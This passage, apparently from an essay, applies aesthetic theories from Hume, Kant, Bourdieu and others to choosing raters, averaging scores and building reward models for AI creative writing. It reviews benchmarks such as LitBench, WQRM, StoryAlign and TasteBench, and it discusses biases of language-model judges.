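| Average of all ten people | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The readers prefer A, the critics prefer B, and C scores highest on the rubric. The stories look almost equally good in the pooled averages, although each of the ten people rated their best story at least three points above their worst.

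A's small lead in the pooled average also depends on how many critics the developer hired. If she added a fourth critic whose scores matched the averages of the other three, B would lead by 6.9 to 6.7. Counting votes would hide the division too, because five readers prefer A, while the other two readers and all three critics prefer B. A reward model fitted to those ten votes alone would give A and B equal rewards.

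### Whom to hire and what counts as a mistake

A response-dependence theorist has to specify subjects, conditions and a response. For a developer, this means deciding which raters to hire, how they should read and what to ask them. The other views have more definite implications for these choices.

| View | Whom to recruit, and how to screen them | Whether to average | What counts as rater error | Choice in the example |
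|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Widely read people who notice planted flaws and have no stake in the author | Yes, because the standard is their joint verdict | A verdict that comes from inexperience, prejudice or haste | B, if the critics pass the screening |
| Kant | Anyone with no private interest in the story who reads it herself | No, because votes can't prove that a story is beautiful | Taking a private pleasure for one that everyone should share | None, from scores alone |
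| Realism | People who independently detect the same changes to a text | Yes, to reduce random error | Missing a quality of the story, even if every rater misses it | B, if the critics detect more than the readers do |
| Relativism | People with different tastes, screened for steady answers | Only among people who share a taste | Going against one's own standard | A for five readers, B for the other two and the critics |
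| The audience view | A random sample of the people who will read the stories, screened only for having read them | Yes | Misreporting one's own enjoyment | A |
| The institutional view | Editors, jurors or others with authority in the field | As the institution's own procedure requires | Misapplying the field's conventions | B, if the critics are its jury |
| Written rules | Anyone who can apply the rubric accurately | Yes, to reduce slips | Misapplying a criterion | C |

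The views differ most on how to treat the two readers who gave B a 9. On the audience view, they are a minority whose enjoyment counts as much as anyone else's. A relativist would say they have different taste and should get different stories. A follower of Hume would ask what they have read, because they may be qualified judges whom the developer missed by looking only for professional critics. Bourdieu would tell her to record the critics' schooling as well, in case it explains why the critics agree.

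On nearly every view, a reader who gives a piece an 8 today and a 4 next month, and can't say what changed, has made an error. The developer should therefore have some raters score the same piece twice.

### The standards behind five existing systems

Reddit votes come closest to the audience view. To turn them into training pairs for LitBench, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and kept a pair only if the vote totals differed by at least 25%. They also required the more popular story to have been posted later, since an earlier story has had more time to collect votes. Bentham could accept all this, because how long a story has been posted doesn't measure how much people enjoy it. But the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, and the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. If people enjoy longer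 stories more, this step removed some of that preference from the data.

The filtering did help. A small reward model trained on the 43,827 carefully filtered pairs was more accurate than the same model trained on about 395,000 lightly filtered pairs, which levelled off at 65%. But the test pairs had gone through the same careful filter, which favoured the model trained on carefully filtered pairs. Fein and colleagues also had a reward model pick the best and worst of 64 new machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six crowd workers broadly agreed with its choices, though telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is easier than choosing between two good ones.

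Chakrabarty and colleagues follow Hume in relying on professionals, but have them edit rather than vote. Their WQRM reward models learn from 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that experts edited, on the assumption that each edited version is better than its draft. An editor who dislikes a paragraph can repair it instead of having to choose between two bad ones. When a WQRM chose among revisions, nine experienced writers agreed with its choice 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the texts differed by more than a point.

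Learning from edits may teach a model what editors remove from machine prose without teaching it what makes a whole story good. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave reward models four stories at a time and checked whether they picked the preferred one. WQRM did so 24% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't show that the editors had bad taste, because WQRM had trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and the preferred stories were chosen by a different standard. Four language models ranked the stories, and people checked the ranking or, when the models strongly disagreed, ranked the stories themselves. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a reward model trained on one group's judgments will work for another's.

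An expert's reasons might carry over better than her edits. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) trained a small language model on about 100 written chains of expert reasoning, drawn from recorded conversations in which a questioner kept asking an expert to explain steps she had skipped. Their team had first tried a rubric with six main dimensions and many subdivisions, but annotators who felt that a paragraph failed as a whole couldn't assign the failure to any one of them.

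Zou and Xu left out personal preferences, such as a dislike of second-person narration, and Hume would approve. They also left out remarks like "this sentence doesn't read right", because an expert can't turn them into reusable reasoning. Hume and Sibley would object, since noticing that a sentence is wrong before being able to say why is much of what they mean by delicacy or taste.

The evidence that the training worked is weak. On 20 pairs of literary choices, the trained model became more sensitive to how well the better choice fitted its context (p = 0.041). But the researchers tested the model at seven points in training and reported the one with the lowest p-value. If those tests had been independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about a quarter of the time. They weren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but probably above 4%. The trained model also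 became worse at predicting how published stories continue, and no person judged its choices.

A developer who wants an institutional standard can use prizes. In *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), six image models produced designs for 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work. A single language model, rather than the prize juries, scored the new designs and the prize-winners on five criteria, without being told which had won. One image model, ArtArk, scored slightly higher on average than the prize-winners, with 79.6 to 78.3 for posters and 80.7 to 80.3 for the other designs.

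The institution supplies the competitors, and a rubric determines who wins. In one case the judge gave a prize-winning advertisement 65 and ArtArk's version 87. A strict institutionalist would call that the judge's error, while a realist would want to look at both advertisements. ArtArk's lead depends on the rubric's weights. Originality, the one criterion on which all six models trailed the prize-winners in both sets, counts for 30% of the score. ArtArk would lose on posters if originality counted for more than about 43%, and on the other designs if it counted for more than about 36%. The benchmark's code is published under the account ArtArk-AI, which is a reason to want an independent test.

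*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a written standard of craft for its benchmark, TasteBench. Three experts decide which of two posters, brand designs, book items or technical designs is better made, more coherent and more suited to its brief, without seeing how popular either one is. TasteBench's rules exclude any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. Applied to the ten people in the example, that rule would keep A against C but drop A against B and B against C, which both split 5-5 and matter most for choosing between critics and readers.

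In the first version of TasteBench, the experts were unanimous on 247 of 250 pairs, so there was nothing to exclude. The better item was also listed first in 96% of pairs, and a program that looked only for clues in the filenames got 91% right. The researchers found these faults themselves and randomised the order before testing five AI models, all of which scored 100% outside the visual category. They reasonably conclude that the pairs were too easy. TasteBench can show that a model recognises poor work, but not yet whose taste the model matches when the two items are closer in quality.

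### How one laboratory advertised for raters

In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI advertised for people to improve the prose of its chatbot, Grok. The advertisement, *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), offered $50 to $70 an hour for ranking and rewriting Grok's answers. Applicants needed editing or copywriting experience, very broad reading and "immediate recognition of 'cheap' vs. 'expensive' prose".

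The advertisement's reading requirement is close to the practice and comparison that Hume requires of good critics. Its language of cheap and expensive is closer to Bourdieu, as is the duty of removing "low-status signaling" from Grok's answers. An editor could cut a cliché because it is overused or because low-status people use it, and the advertisement doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

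Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* describes a separate listing that paid $40 to $125 an hour. Novelists had to meet at least two of five conditions: a deal with a major publisher, sales of more than 50,000 copies, ten or more stories in major outlets, recognition from a major award, or critical acclaim. The conditions combine the audience's standard with those of institutions and critics. One novelist could qualify through sales and a publishing deal despite bad reviews, and another through awards and reviews despite having few readers. If the two preferred different stories, averaging their scores would mix two standards without anyone having decided to.

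All five conditions concern the applicants' own writing. A good novelist may be a poor judge of stories unlike her own, so xAI would learn more by giving applicants unfamiliar stories with planted flaws.

### A language model as Hume's true judge

If a language model could be Hume's true judge, there would be less need to hire human raters. The idea has some appeal because a model is trained on more text than any critic could read and has no personal ties to the writers it would judge. A model does better on some of Hume's five traits than on others.

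When Chakrabarty and colleagues tested leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1, on their benchmark of writing quality, the models scored at most a few points above chance. WQRM reached 74% after training on 1,000 of the edited paragraphs. Although practice looks like a model's strongest point, wide reading seems to have helped much less than a little practice at judging. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test that before relying on one.

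A model can also compare dozens of stories at once, but its verdict may depend on their order, and Hume would not trust a critic whose judgment changed for that reason. Fein and colleagues had to present each pair to their model judges in both orders and average the results.

The evidence on delicacy is limited. GPT-5 was poor at finding expressions that professional writers thought didn't fit their context. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73% of the time when the stories differed mainly in fluency, but only 63% of the time when they differed mainly in coherence. That suggests GPT-4o detected differences in fluency more reliably than differences in coherence. Since other language models helped to choose the preferred stories, some of its success may come from preferences that models share.

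Models do worst on freedom from prejudice. Chakrabarty and colleagues show one preferring its own paragraph, partly for its "emotional depth", to a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over human ones. In the experiment with Queneau's styles, a false label changed models' choices more than people's. A developer who used such a judge to train a writing model could reinforce the habits she was trying to remove.

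Good sense is harder to assess. Fein and colleagues found that reward models trained to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were 72% accurate, compared with 78% for the best models that gave only a verdict. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that reasoning did not meaningfully improve models' agreement with people about how creative pictures were. These results are evidence against using reasoning to predict ordinary people's ratings. They are weaker evidence about good sense, because a sensible judge might reason her way to a verdict that Reddit's voters reject.

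Hume bases a judge's verdict on the pleasure she feels, and even a model with all five traits might feel nothing. A defender could reply that a model needn't feel pleasure to predict it, just as a thermometer needn't feel hot to measure temperature. If a model reliably predicted what true judges enjoy, a developer could use it in their place. But the human judges would still set the standard, and the developer would have to find some of them to train the model and to check it later.

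Using many models doesn't solve this, because a joint verdict needs independent judges. Asking one model a hundred times is more like asking one judge a hundred times than asking a hundred judges, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. The best current use of a model is therefore to extend the judgments of known people to more stories, and to check the results regularly against new judgments by those people.

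### Acting without knowing which view is right

If a developer finds several of these views plausible, the simplest precaution is to keep the scores separate. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a single average hides where professionals agree and where they differ. Separate scores would show the developer that critics and readers disagree about A, but she would still have to decide which story to reward.

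If she is unsure whether critics or readers set the standard, she could train a reward model on each group's scores and combine the results, weighting each group by her confidence in it. In the example, B beats A if the critics get more than about a third of the weight. But the critics' averages run from 4.3 to 8.7 and the readers' only from 5.9 to 8.0, so the critics have more influence for the same weight. If she rescales the scores so that each group's worst story gets 0 and its best gets 1, B wins only if the critics get more than half the weight. She can't tell from the ratings which calculation is right, because a critic's point and a reader's point may not represent the same difference in quality.

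If she weights the critics, the readers and the rubric equally, C wins with 7.3, against 6.5 for B and 6.1 for A. C also wins if she judges each story by the lowest of its three scores. Yet none of the ten people likes C best. That may be acceptable for a story that every child in a school has to read, where avoiding a serious failure matters more than finding a great story. But choosing stories this way is a bad way to train a model to write novels, since the model would learn to write what nobody strongly objects to.

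Combining several reward models can also keep a writing model from getting a high score with flashy images alone, because an image that wins quick votes may score badly with a reward model trained on careful critics' judgments. This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. Two reward models built from the same language model may both inherit its bias toward machine-written prose.

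The developer can avoid some of these compromises by letting users choose. The seven readers' average enjoyment is 8.0 if everyone gets A, but rises to 8.4 if the two who prefer B get B instead. Critics who use the system can have B as well. Letting users choose suits a relativist best, but Hume could accept it for blameless differences of temperament. It makes most sense where each expert's answers are steady but the experts still disagree, for example about how ornate the prose should be. Where they agree that a plot contradicts itself, the developer can correct the fault for everyone except users who ask for a contradictory plot.

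User control works less well when people don't know what else they could choose. A reader who has read only stories like A can't ask for one like B, and her first choice may reflect the easy appeal that kitsch relies on. The developer could occasionally show her a story like B with a critic's explanation of what to look for, then ask her a week later which of the two she would rather reread.
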